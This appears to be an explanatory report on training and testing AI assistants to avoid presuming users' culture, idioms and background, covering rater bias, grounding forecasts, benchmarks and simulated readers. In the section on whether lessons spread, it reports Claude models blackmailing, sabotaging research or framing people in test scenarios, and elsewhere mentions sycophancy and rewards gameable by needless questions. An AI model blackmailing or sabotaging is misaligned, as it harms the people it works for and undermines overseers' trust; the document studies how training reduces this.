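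In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), 605 participants from the United States and Latin America discussed subjects such as the death penalty with a Llama model. One version of the model presented the range of views within the United States or a Latin American country, while another was stubborn and gave no cultural background. The first version increased Americans' empathy towards other cultures, but not Latin Americans'. Because the versions differed in both openness and cultural content, the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The result still gives developers a reason not to assume that what works for Americans will work for everyone.

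### Which manner suits which task

The evidence favors different defaults for different tasks, with varying strength.

| Task | Better-supported default | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | Standard wording, without an uninvited sociolect | Fairly good for African American English; mixed for Queer slang |
| Health advice in French or German | *vous* in French; *Sie* in German if the users' ages vary | Weak, from one short scripted chat |
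| Recommending entertainment | Friendly or serious, but no teasing | Moderate, from one German-language experiment |
| Casual conversation | Slang for users who choose it | Suggestive, from comments and an even split in preferences |
| Emotional support | Possibly a chatbot whose visible identity matches the user's | Weak, and not evidence for imitating dialect |
| Speaking aloud | Possibly a familiar accent with standard wording | Weak, from eight raters |

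An assistant does best to keep its distance when the user wants a fact or has to rely on the answer, and to speak familiarly when the user is partly there to enjoy the conversation. The case for matching users' speech is weakened because people who share a background often disagree about how an assistant should talk to them. Everyone in the Queer slang group used the slang, but only half chose the agent that used it. An assistant that knew their identity would still have guessed wrong about half the time, which it could have avoided by letting them choose.

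## How suitable distance could be trained

Users can pick a manner only after seeing the assistant's default, which comes largely from training. The later stages of training often depend on people choosing between two replies. These people can favor the reply with the football joke even when most users would be better off without it.

### What a rater can't see

In preference optimization, a rater typically reads one request and two replies, then picks the better reply. Suppose the request is about roasting a chicken and the replies differ in one sentence:

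> A. "Don't spike the ball on the one-yard line. Check the thigh first."
>
> B. "The chicken can look ready before it is. Check the thigh first."

Megan, who rates replies in Ohio, gets the football reference, enjoys it and picks A. Arjun rates replies in Pune and has never watched American football. If he notices that he has missed something, he picks B. But he may assume "spike" refers to the thermometer, find A livelier and pick it too.

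Both raters have done what the developer asked. Megan has no reason to think about Arjun, and Arjun can't report a misunderstanding he hasn't noticed. They don't have a chicken in the oven themselves, and they won't hear from a user who gives up because of A.

Each rater's choice also counts as one vote, no matter how much the response helps or hurts that rater. Suppose response A contains an unexplained reference that 60 of 100 raters know. Those 60 pick A and the other 40 pick B, so A wins. But with the payoffs from the first worked example, where an unexplained reference gains 1 if the reader knows it and loses 4 if not, A scores −1 on average and B scores 0.

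Developers often use such votes to train a scorer, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. In a common version, if a share *s* of raters picks A over B, the scorer learns this difference:

> score of A − score of B = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

With 60 percent of the votes, A scores 0.41 higher. Unless the scorer is given information about the rater or the user, it rates A higher for everyone, even though A is better only for people like Megan. Training then pushes the assistant towards A with every user. This adds to the harm found in the 2023 grounding experiments, where preference optimization made a model worse at choosing when to ask questions.

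### What chat logs add

Real conversations include the user's next message, which raters never see. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) sorts what users and assistants do in these conversations into three groups of grounding acts. The examples here are invented.

| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing: the speaker has understood | Expected next turn | The assistant gives the recipe |
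| | Acknowledgment | "Got it, a 1.5 kg chicken." |
| | Follow-up | "What should I serve with it?" |
| Disambiguating: understanding is uncertain | Clarification | "Do you mean a whole chicken?" |
| | Overresponse | The recipe, plus a history of roasting |
| Addressing: something has gone wrong | Repair | "I meant Celsius." |
| | Reformulation | The user asks the same thing in other words |
| | Restart | The user opens a new chat and tries again |

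The English conversations came from three collections. WildChat contains chats with OpenAI models from people who agreed to share them in return for free access, and Bing Chat contains chats with Microsoft's service. In MultiWOZ, people talked to a human who played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the acts, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of three of the researchers on a sample of 108 messages.

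The claim that models ask for clarification a third as often as people compares AI systems, which asked in 2 percent of their turns, with their users, who asked in 6 percent of theirs. Users and assistants have different jobs in a conversation, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2 percent of their turns. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models ask less often than a person in the same role would.

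The other differences are larger. Users sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the AI systems did, and 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The AI systems overresponded in 45 percent of their turns and the human assistants in 5 percent. The three collections had different tasks, so some of this gap comes from what people were asking for.

Users also had to correct the AI systems often. They reformulated requests at a rate of 5 percent and repaired them at a rate of 18 percent, compared with 4 and 3 percent with a human assistant. The 5 and 18 percent figures may have been swapped, because the paper later describes 10.7 percent, the share of WildChat sessions that restarted a request from the previous half hour, as higher than the repair rate. A developer who looked at each session separately would have counted many of those abandoned first attempts as finished.

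Trouble in a conversation tended to continue. In WildChat, 12 percent of conversations began with an addressing act, but after one such act, the user's next message contained another 30 percent of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 percent. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, though a hard request or a demanding user could produce the same pattern.

### Predicting trouble before the reply

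Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small Llama model as a forecaster. Given a user's message, it predicts what kind of grounding act the user's next message will contain, before the assistant has replied. To train it, they added a label for that next act after each user message in WildChat.

Given one message that led to a particular kind of act and one that didn't, the forecaster would rank them correctly about 61 percent of the time. Guessing would get 50 percent, and GPT-4o-mini with a few examples got 51. The forecaster found some signal but would often be wrong about an individual user.

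RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. An assistant should ask for clarification if someone writes "I need to remove a heart" or "What causes tailbone pain?" It should offer a follow-up on a collaborative task such as naming a blog, and do neither when the request is already clear. The benchmark penalizes needless questions as well as missing ones.

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23 percent. They were right 96 percent of the time on requests that needed no question, but 2 percent of the time on the rest. The smaller Llama model reached 54.5 percent when the forecaster decided whether to add an instruction to clarify or follow up, compared with 27 percent for the best model without this help. Shaikh and colleagues describe the lead as at least 32 percent, but the scores in their table differ by 27.5 points.

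That is a large gain, but an assistant that answered every message with a clarifying question would score nearly as well. Clarification is the correct response to 291 of the 578 test messages, so that assistant would score 50.3 percent, only about four points less than the one that uses the forecast. The assistant that uses the forecast behaves far better, since always asking would fail on every clear request, but the total score hardly reflects this.

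The benchmark also favors the forecaster. The researchers kept messages whose outcome a forecaster had predicted correctly, then chose those it had predicted most confidently. They trained separate forecasters for the training and test portions to prevent leaks, but all of them learned from users of the same service. The score also depends only on whether the assistant asked a question, so a silly question scores as high as a useful one.

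For missed idioms, the biggest weakness is the group of messages labeled as needing no grounding, which includes cases where the user was expected to change the subject or leave. Some of those users got what they wanted, but others may have been confused, and a forecaster trained on these labels treats both as satisfied. It would probably also classify the chicken question as clear, because nothing in it shows that "400" will be a problem.

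### Instructions that training can absorb

A developer can try changing the instructions before changing the model. In the CAPRI experiments, telling models to infer the user's background before answering largely closed the gap between naming a country and choosing its units. The instructions can also name the audience, an approach that Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel tested on English-to-Japanese translations in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025).

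GPT-4.5 translated five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese, using three different prompts. The emails were a request for more time, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you note. One prompt only asked for a translation. Another said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor. The longest added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as those for titles and opening phrases. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations on a scale from 1 to 7.

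| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Name the audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Name the audience and give etiquette rules | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Naming the audience made the emails significantly more appropriate than plain translation did. The further gain from the etiquette rules was not significant, and only the longest prompt made people significantly more willing to comply. The simplest prompt already scored well, which left limited room to improve.

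The prompt that named the audience also contained instructions for GPT-4.5 to act as an experienced translator with a background in Japanese etiquette and to use a polite and respectful tone. The audience, the role, or the tone instruction could account for the 0.20-point gain. A cleaner test would add only the sentence "The reader is a Japanese supervisor."

Some changes were plainly useful. The simplest prompt produced supervisors' first names with a Japanese honorific, while naming the audience produced surnames. Other changes altered the meaning. In the request for more time, the American blames a dashboard that a colleague hasn't updated. With the etiquette rules, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese reader may take this as ordinary humility, but it admits a fault that the original didn't mention, and the raters couldn't object to the addition because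 they never saw the English.

The audience in this experiment was also known. A developer can't write "The reader is Japanese" at the top of a conversation with a stranger, but could write "You don't know where the reader lives, so use wording that works in several countries." The translation results give some reason to try this, but they aren't evidence that it works.

A developer can also use a good instruction to create training data, by generating replies with the instruction and then training the model to produce the same replies without it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) used this method to train ethical behavior. For the chicken recipe, the training data would include the question and a reply with both temperatures, but not the instruction to consider who might be reading.

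### Giving later turns their due

Another approach is to reward the assistant for how the conversation turns out. Suppose 60 percent of cooks have Celsius ovens and people rate each reply out of 10. The ratings below are invented.

| First reply | Rated alone | Average at the end of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fahrenheit only | 8 | 5 |
| "Does your oven use Celsius or Fahrenheit?" | 4 | 7 |
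| Both temperatures | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The Fahrenheit reply looks best to a rater who happens to have a Fahrenheit oven. By the end of the conversation, cooks with those ovens still rate it 8, but the others, who have had to come back or convert the figure, rate it 3, so the average is 5. The question looks worst on its own, but it helps one turn later. Giving both temperatures does even better because it helps everyone immediately. Training on outcomes should therefore reward useful questions without teaching the assistant that asking is good in itself.

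Shaikh and colleagues suggest using their forecaster as a reward in training, but didn't test this. The forecaster couldn't do the job alone because it makes its prediction before the assistant replies, so it would give the same score to A and B in Megan and Arjun's comparison. A developer would have to combine it with a rule, such as extra credit for asking a question when the forecast is bad. The assistant could then earn that credit with any question, unless somebody also checked whether the answer was useful.

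Logs provide outcomes only for replies that an assistant has already sent to real people. To test new replies, a developer can use a second model to play the user. Shaikh and colleagues note that their forecaster can produce simulated user messages because they trained it on what users wrote as well as on the labels. Simulation is flawed for testing idioms because the model can interpret phrases that the user it plays would not understand. A model playing a cook in Hanoi, for example, has to respond as if "spiking the ball" were unfamiliar. It may then signal confusion where a real cook would misunderstand the phrase without noticing and carry on.

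Outcomes also need careful definition. Rewarding long conversations could teach the assistant to be unclear, since confused users write back. The absence of complaints is also a poor measure, because it would reward the assistant when users give up. Restarts are a better clue, because a user who asks the same thing again in a new chat probably didn't get what they needed the first time. Of the three collections, only WildChat had the user IDs needed to find restarts.

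### Raters from several backgrounds

Megan's vote would do less damage if the other raters were more like the assistant's users. Suppose people who know the football phrase pick reply A 70 percent of the time, and so do people who don't know it and don't realize they have missed something. People who don't know it but realize they have missed something pick A 30 percent of the time.

| Raters | Share choosing A | Learned lead for A |
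|---|---|---|
| 80% know the phrase; the others all notice | 62% | +0.49 |
| 20% know the phrase; the others all notice | 38% | −0.49 |
| 20% know the phrase; half of the others notice | 54% | +0.16 |

Changing who rates the replies reverses what the assistant learns, but only if the raters notice what they have missed. In the last row, four in five raters don't know the phrase, yet the football line still scores higher. Given how much listeners overestimated their understanding in the experiments with Chinese and Spanish recordings, this row may be more realistic than the one above it.

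A developer could reduce the problem by asking raters to write down what they would do next before they choose a reply. Arjun would write something about the thermometer, and his vote for A would then count for less. Writing an answer takes more effort than clicking, so it would make sense to ask for one only when a reply contains an idiom, a joke or a local reference.

Nationality alone is also a poor way to pick raters. Someone in Pune who rates English replies all day has probably seen more American idioms than a neighbor who uses the assistant once a month. People within a group also disagree, as the speakers of Queer slang did, so three or four raters couldn't represent a whole group.

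Even if the raters are perfectly representative, the developer must still decide how to combine their votes. A scorer trained on everyone's votes favors the majority. One that is also given each rater's background can learn that A suits Megan and B suits Arjun, but at the first message the assistant still can't tell which of them is writing. The developer could instead judge each reply by its score in the group that likes it least. That would favor plain wording or a short gloss, which Megan would enjoy somewhat less. Her loss is easy to accept when the reply gives a medicine dose, but it may not be when the reply recommends a film.

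### Whether the lesson spreads

A model that learns to give recipe temperatures in both Fahrenheit and Celsius may still use the American idiom "punt on" when telling a taxpayer in Leeds not to put off a tax return. Developers can't write an example for every idiom and subject, so training is useful mainly if the model applies what it learned to cases the examples don't cover.

The best evidence on this comes from research on much more serious behavior. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in tests with fictional scenarios. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent.

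Filtering the examples with the scorer then used in preference training worked even less well than filtering them with a model told to look for misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues think the scorer was bad at judging what behavior was appropriate in these situations. A scorer trained by people like Megan could be similarly bad at judging idioms.

Training on situations like the tests improved the test results, but it didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Training worked better with examples in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, so Claude had nothing to gain from misbehaving. This set was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like examples but improved the test results as much, and the model also did better in an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut blackmail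 from 65 to 19 percent. Models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

A comparable training set for suitable distance might contain requests from users who need help writing to strangers, such as a request for a wedding toast for guests from three countries or a fire notice for a hostel. The assistant would explain why a certain joke might leave some readers out and when to keep it anyway. If the ethical result carries over, these examples could teach the assistant more than thousands of recipes that don't mention football.

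However, Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the results on ethical dilemmas, where some training generalized widely and some didn't. Neither Lindsey nor Kutasov and colleagues tested idioms, jokes or assumptions about a user's background. Blackmail is wrong whoever the user is, but the football line is a good choice for some people, so a model could learn the principle and still misjudge who is reading.

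The same examples can also teach different principles. Replacing a thousand football jokes with plain replies might teach a model to consider what the reader knows, but it might equally teach the model to avoid sports, America or humor. Nobody can tell from the plain replies alone which principle it has learned. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand. A document that explains why an unexplained reference can fail might therefore steer a model towards the intended principle.

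*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a more hopeful example, in which AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audited conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Sycophancy is closer to suitable distance than blackmail is, because it is a problem of manner as well as honesty. But the agents started with good benchmarks for each failure, and there is no equally established test for presuming too much about a user.

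### Training too far in the other direction

A developer who succeeds too well might end up with this:

> Before I answer, which country are you in, and does your oven use Celsius or Fahrenheit? Roasting a chicken is a piece of cake (an English idiom meaning it is easy). Please note that customs regarding poultry may differ in your region.

A badly designed reward can train an assistant to ask unnecessary questions, explain jokes that need no explanation, and write impersonally, because each of these is an easy way to score well.

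| Failure | What could teach it | What to add to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant questions | Credit for asking, whatever the answer changes | Clear requests where the best reply asks nothing |
| Stiff prose | A penalty for every joke or casual phrase | Warm replies that rely on nothing the user hasn't mentioned |
| A disclaimer on every idiom | Credit for any explanation | Users who used the idiom first and get it back unexplained |

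Constant questions would be the easiest problem to miss, because an assistant that always asks does so well on RIFTS. Prose could become stiff if raters reject A for mentioning football and the scorer learns from their ratings to penalize cheerfulness. This is more likely when A is compared only with a plain reply, because the two differ in warmth as well as in what they assume. Adding a third reply that is warm without the football, such as "Your guests are in for a treat. The chicken can look ready before it is", lets raters reward warmth separately.

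If "piece of cake" needs a disclaimer about cake, the assistant can write "easy" instead. Disclaimers are tempting because each takes only a few words.

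## How to measure whether an assistant assumes too much or too little

After developers train an assistant to presume less, they need to test its replies with readers to find out whether it still confuses some of them and whether it now explains things that nobody needed explained. Counting the idioms in its replies can't replace this test, because an idiom that is clear to a reader in Ohio may baffle one in Pune.

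### A test with real readers

A developer could run the test in six steps:

1. Choose some requests and keep their wording fixed. Include some where a misunderstanding is expensive, such as a medicine dose, and some where it is cheap, such as a film recommendation.
2. Vary what the assistant can learn about the user, from no cue at all, through a weak cue such as a spelling or a shop, to an explicit statement such as "I live in Manila." CAPRI's six cue levels are a good model.
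3. Collect several replies to each version, because a model rarely writes the same reply twice.
4. Count the markers of familiarity in each reply. Note which ones come with a gloss and which ones claim membership in the user's group.
5. Show the replies to readers from each background. Give some readers, chosen at random, a plain version of the same reply.
6. Ask readers what they would do next and how sure they are. Only then ask whether the reply treated them as part of a group they don't belong to, seemed meant for somebody else, explained things they already knew, or felt cold.

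The order in step 6 matters because asking about idioms first would alert readers that there was something to misunderstand. The plain version shows how much of the misreading comes from the idiom. Suppose 40 percent of readers in Hanoi misread the football version of the chicken recipe. If 35 percent misread the plain version, the football idiom accounts for only about five points, and the rest of the recipe needs revising.

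The questions about feelings have to be separate because the remedies differ. The assistant should stop calling a user "mate" if they dislike it, since they may already understand every word, but a user shut out by the football line may be happy with an explanation.

*Translating Legalese* (2023), a precedent for much of this design, describes a survey of 120 people, half of them with a college degree, who read about US Supreme Court decisions. For each decision, each reader randomly received either a professional summary or one that GPT-4 had written at a seventh-grade level. The researchers scored comprehension questions separately from opinions about the summaries. A test for assistants could recruit readers by country or profession in the same way.

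Each group needs a reasonable number of readers. If 40 percent of a large group understands a phrase, the result from four randomly chosen members will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. With 50 members, the typical error falls to about seven.

### Why one score isn't enough

A preference score would merge all these answers. A cook like Arjun in Pune may misread the football line and still give it a high mark, while another may understand it but give it a low mark for being too chatty. If the average is low, the developer doesn't know whether to explain the reference or remove it.

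Even a direct count of misunderstandings rewards the wrong behavior if it is the only score. Suppose 60 of 100 readers know a phrase. The invented figures below show how four assistants might treat these readers.

| Assistant | Readers who don't know the phrase and get it unexplained | Readers who know the phrase and get an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the phrase and never explains it | 40 | 0 |
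| Uses the phrase and always explains it | 0 | 60 |
| Explains it when the user seems unlikely to know it | 10 | 15 |
| Always uses plain wording | 0 | 0 |

The developer should count both presumption and over-explaining, because an assistant could score perfectly on the first by always explaining, or on the second by never explaining. The developer should also measure whether replies felt cold, since plain wording avoids both errors but can still feel cold.

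Assuming too much should count as a worse error than assuming too little. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compares machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity, and found that the simplest ones greatly helped newcomers and didn't measurably hurt readers who knew the subject. Readers with the least knowledge of a topic scored the simplest summaries 1.65 points higher for reading ease than the most complex ones, and 1.10 points higher for understanding. Among readers at the fourth of five levels of familiarity, the differences were −0.05 and −0.08, neither of them significant.

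That supports penalizing an assistant more for losing a reader than for telling them something they already know, but it doesn't show that over-explaining is harmless. A simple summary can be pleasant to read, but a recipe that explains the idiom "piece of cake" interrupts the reader, and the annoyance may grow with each reply.

### What an average hides

Another invented example shows why the developer should report each group's result separately. Suppose 95 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B understand a reference. If the groups are equal in size, the average is (95 + 40) / 2, or 67.5 percent. A reader who saw only that average might think the reference was moderately difficult for everyone, when it is much harder for group B.

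Now suppose the developer asks the model how likely a reader is to understand the reference, and it answers 90 percent.

| Readers | Share who understand | Model's estimate of 90% is |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 5 points too low |
| Group B | 40% | 50 points too high |
| Both, in equal numbers | 67.5% | 22.5 points too high |
| Both, with nine from A for every one from B | 89.5% | 0.5 points too high |

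With nine readers from A for every one from B, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but it is still 50 points too confident about group B. A developer who recruited mostly Americans could get this result and conclude that the assistant judges its users accurately.

If groups A and B are the same size, correcting the model's estimate to 67.5 percent would make it right on average, but it would still be 27.5 points too low for A and too high for B. The model needs a separate estimate for each group. When it has no cue about a reader's group, it also needs to account for the large difference between the readers its single estimate covers.

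The error affects what the assistant writes. With the payoffs from the first worked example and 90 percent confidence, the expected payoff is 0.50 for an unexplained reference and 0.49 for a glossed one, so the assistant leaves the reference unexplained. The actual average payoff is then 0.75 in group A and −2.00 in group B, compared with 0.55 and −0.06 for the gloss. A slightly less confident model would have added the gloss and avoided almost all of the harm to group B.

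### What existing tests cover

Several existing tests cover parts of this design. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares cues by having seven models write short texts on everyday subjects, such as a person having dinner. A neutral prompt gave no background, an explicit prompt named the person's country, and an implicit prompt used a typical name, such as Juan for Spain. The prompts covered 13 languages and 19 countries and regions, and each model wrote 500 texts per prompt.

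GPT-4o-mini then picked out items such as dishes, clothes and books, and a program looked up their origins in Wikidata, a public database. Zhao and colleagues calculated four scores:

- granularity, or how specific the items are ("Kung Pao chicken" scores higher than "vegetable");
- diversity, or how many different items appear;
- culture specificity, or the share of items associated with the country in question;
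- consensus, or how far the items overlap when the prompt is in a different language.

Llama 3's texts included many items from Turkey and China when the prompts were neutral but written in Turkish and Chinese, so the language itself was a cue. Naming the country usually made texts more culture-specific, and using a typical name had a smaller effect. These increases were largest for English prompts across nearly all models and countries. The texts could also have very little variety. In one set of 500 English texts about an American and a book, 499 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

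A high score for culture specificity isn't always good, since a model that suggested paella to every Spaniard would get full marks. To measure presumption, a developer should look at the neutral prompts, where a strong leaning towards any one country is a warning sign. The weaker effect of names may be sensible, since many people called Juan have never lived in Spain.

These texts describe a person rather than address one, so they can't show how a model would speak to Juan. No readers judged them, and the scores don't measure idioms or jokes. Zhao and colleagues also dropped Hausa and Yoruba because the open models wrote them poorly, so the results leave out users whom a model may serve worst.

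*BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how an assistant addresses someone. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders and strangers, *tumi* for peers and some younger people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. The paper tested twelve models on 1,719 questions that native speakers in Bangladesh had written about forms of address, family terms and customs. In 590 of these, models had to choose the "you" that suited a described situation, and native speakers accepted two answers for 157 of those 590.

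On all the questions about address, including titles and family terms, the models scored between 46 and 81 percent. Most models, when they chose the wrong "you", usually chose one that was too formal. Mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in cases where an older person spoke to a younger one. The mix of questions may explain some of this imbalance, since a model can't be too formal when *apni* is the right answer. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that models hedge more than people do.

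For six models, the researchers could also see how much probability the model gave each pronoun. On a typical question with two acceptable answers, five of the six put practically all the probability on one, as they did when only one answer was right. This may not be a mistake, since a person who always says *tumi* where both *tumi* and *apni* are fine offends nobody. But the probability would mislead a developer who read it as the share of Bangladeshis who would choose the same word.

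The models also assumed a religious background. Muslim and Hindu families in Bangladesh use different words for some relatives, and 11 of the 12 models confused these words significantly more often in one direction, usually by giving a Hindu character a Muslim family term. This sometimes happened even when the character had a recognizably Hindu name.

The benchmark covers only standard Bangla, so a model that correctly used a regional form from Sylhet or Chittagong could lose points. Its situations state people's ages and relationships, which an assistant usually doesn't know when a stranger opens a chat. Native speakers judged which word was proper, but nobody reported how it felt to receive the wrong one.

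*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, from February 2026, adds an objective measure, whether a finished puzzle matches its target. Forty people in the United Kingdom each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text message. As in Poelitz and colleagues' experiment on uncertainty, one partner saw the target and the other placed the pieces. The person gave the instructions in half of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 did in the rest. In half of the pairs, the instructor could also see the partner's progress.

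Pairs with this shared view completed significantly more puzzles, as earlier research on human pairs would suggest. But neither kind of pair improved with practice. Without the shared view, people and the model less often asked for clarification or corrected each other, even though they made more mistakes. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board, then moved on to the next piece.

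The results show why a developer shouldn't treat short messages or a lack of questions as signs of understanding. GPT-4.1's instructions became shorter over time when it couldn't see its partner's progress, apparently because it did less to clarify them. People adopted the model's labels for pieces, such as "ID16", but it rarely adopted their wording.

This benchmark tests personal common ground, which partners build as they work. It barely tests communal common ground, because every participant was a fluent English speaker living in one country and the pieces were abstract patterns. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and GPT-5.2 labeled messages as clarifications or repairs.

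### Readers played by models

A model given a persona prompt is an unreliable substitute for readers in a dozen countries, though recruiting those readers is slow and expensive. As with the simulated cook in Hanoi, the model's output reflects knowledge that the real readers wouldn't have, and instructing it to ignore that knowledge often fails.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils who had taken reading tests. The pupils answered 69 percent of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who "may not always answer correctly", got 96 to 99 percent right. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than any of the models did. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by limiting how much of the text a model could use when it answered. Limiting the text wouldn't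 help with the football line, because the model's knowledge of football doesn't come from the recipe.

Long conversations can make the problem worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that were supposed to hold specific misconceptions while teachers practiced on them. The researchers reran moments when a pupil had shown too much knowledge. With GPT-5.3-chat, the error returned in 62 percent of subtraction cases when the model saw a single question, and in 70 to 90 percent when it had a conversation as context. In science, the figures were 22 percent and 33 to 47 percent. These cases had all gone wrong once already, so the error should be less common in ordinary conversations.

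More capable models generally did better in Xu and colleagues' experiment but worse in Balog and Bakken's. This may be because Xu and colleagues spelled out what each pupil didn't know, whereas Balog and Bakken gave only an age and a school grade. A developer could likewise tell a model, "You have never heard of spiking the ball," but would then be supplying the fact they were running the test to discover.

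*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests a more flexible method, in which a second model estimates the probability that a person with a certain background knows a fact. The simulated person then uses the fact with that probability. This could reproduce the 95 and 40 percent in the invented example if someone had first found those numbers by asking real people.

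Persona prompts also make groups seem more uniform than they are. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four older models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Some also resembled an outsider's imitation of the group more than the group's own answers. For instance, some of GPT-4's replies as a Black woman began "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey". A simulated reader like that might welcome the slang that many of Basoah and colleagues' real participants turned down.

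A lack of variety within groups can make the differences between them look more important. Statisticians often measure the share of variation that group membership explains:

> share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

If the variation is 1 between groups and 9 within them, group membership explains 10 percent of the total variation. If a model reduces the variation within groups to 1, membership explains 50 percent, although the groups are no further apart.

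*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found much larger distortions when four models answered survey questions as people with given demographics. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and larger models were no better. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer, the overall totals were close to the real ones. A simulated panel could therefore match the 67.5 percent average even if its estimates for both groups were wrong.

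The evidence on whether simulated personas exaggerate or erase differences between groups is mixed. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personas from groups with substantially different views often gave very similar answers. The direction of the error may depend on the questions and the models. A developer who doesn't know the direction for a given simulation can't use it to measure how much groups differ.

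Simulated users also behave differently from real users in conversation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave the same customer-service tasks to simulated users and to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, then compared an assistant's success rates at six levels of difficulty. The average gap between simulated and real users was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The simulation was therefore less reliable for speakers of African American English, whom the assistant also served worse.

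The simulated users asked questions in 19 percent of their messages, compared with 10 percent for people overall and 4 percent for the Nigerian participants. A developer who relied on them could overestimate how often a confused user will ask a question. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the gaps in success rates, but a developer needs data from real people to know which habits to correct.

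### Estimates and model judges

Models estimate a group's views more accurately when they don't role-play its members. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. One model's estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Small panels are noisy, so a model that is 20 points off can be more accurate than a panel of four readers, which is typically 24 points off, but not more accurate than a panel of 50.

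The models' estimates became less accurate as groups became more specific, and generally as they became smaller. People were also better than most models at identifying how the judgments of men and non-binary people differed. Judging whether a comment is toxic is also different from understanding it. Still, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) also favors estimates over role-play. In tests of where people click on a screen, simulating the whole population at once matched real users better than simulating participants one at a time.

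A developer might also use a model to judge the assistant's replies. Xu and colleagues had four models judge whether simulated pupils had shown too much knowledge. At least three of the models agreed in 86 percent of cases, but people who reviewed about 200 of those cases agreed with the majority only 81 percent of the time. Adding more judges may not help much. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed with one another about which questions were difficult, but that their estimates differed from students' actual experience.

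Readability formulas are even less suitable for idioms. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard for readability and explains that many researchers use automatic measures because people are slow and expensive. One common formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

> grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

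"Don't spike the ball on the one-yard line" has nine words, counting "one-yard" as two, and nine syllables, so its grade is −0.3. "The chicken can look ready before it is" has eight words and eleven syllables, so its grade is 3.8. By this measure, the football line is easier than the plain warning.

### When to recruit people

Models are useful for the parts of the test where a person can easily check their work, such as generating replies, making a first count of idioms and suggesting which phrases might cause trouble. Wang and colleagues also accept simulated participants as a supplement to real ones, for example in a pilot study or when the material could distress people.

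A developer needs real readers to find out whether people understand a phrase, because a model can't reliably imitate not knowing it. The developer also needs them when the group is small or specific, when a mistake could be dangerous, or when the question is whether wording feels mocking or presumptuous. Amin and colleagues add that in high-stakes decisions, the people affected may have a right to take part even if a model could predict their answers.

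To save money, a developer could have a model sort phrases by risk and show readers mainly the doubtful ones. The readers should also see a random sample of the phrases the model rated safe. Otherwise, the developer won't find the problematic idioms the model missed.
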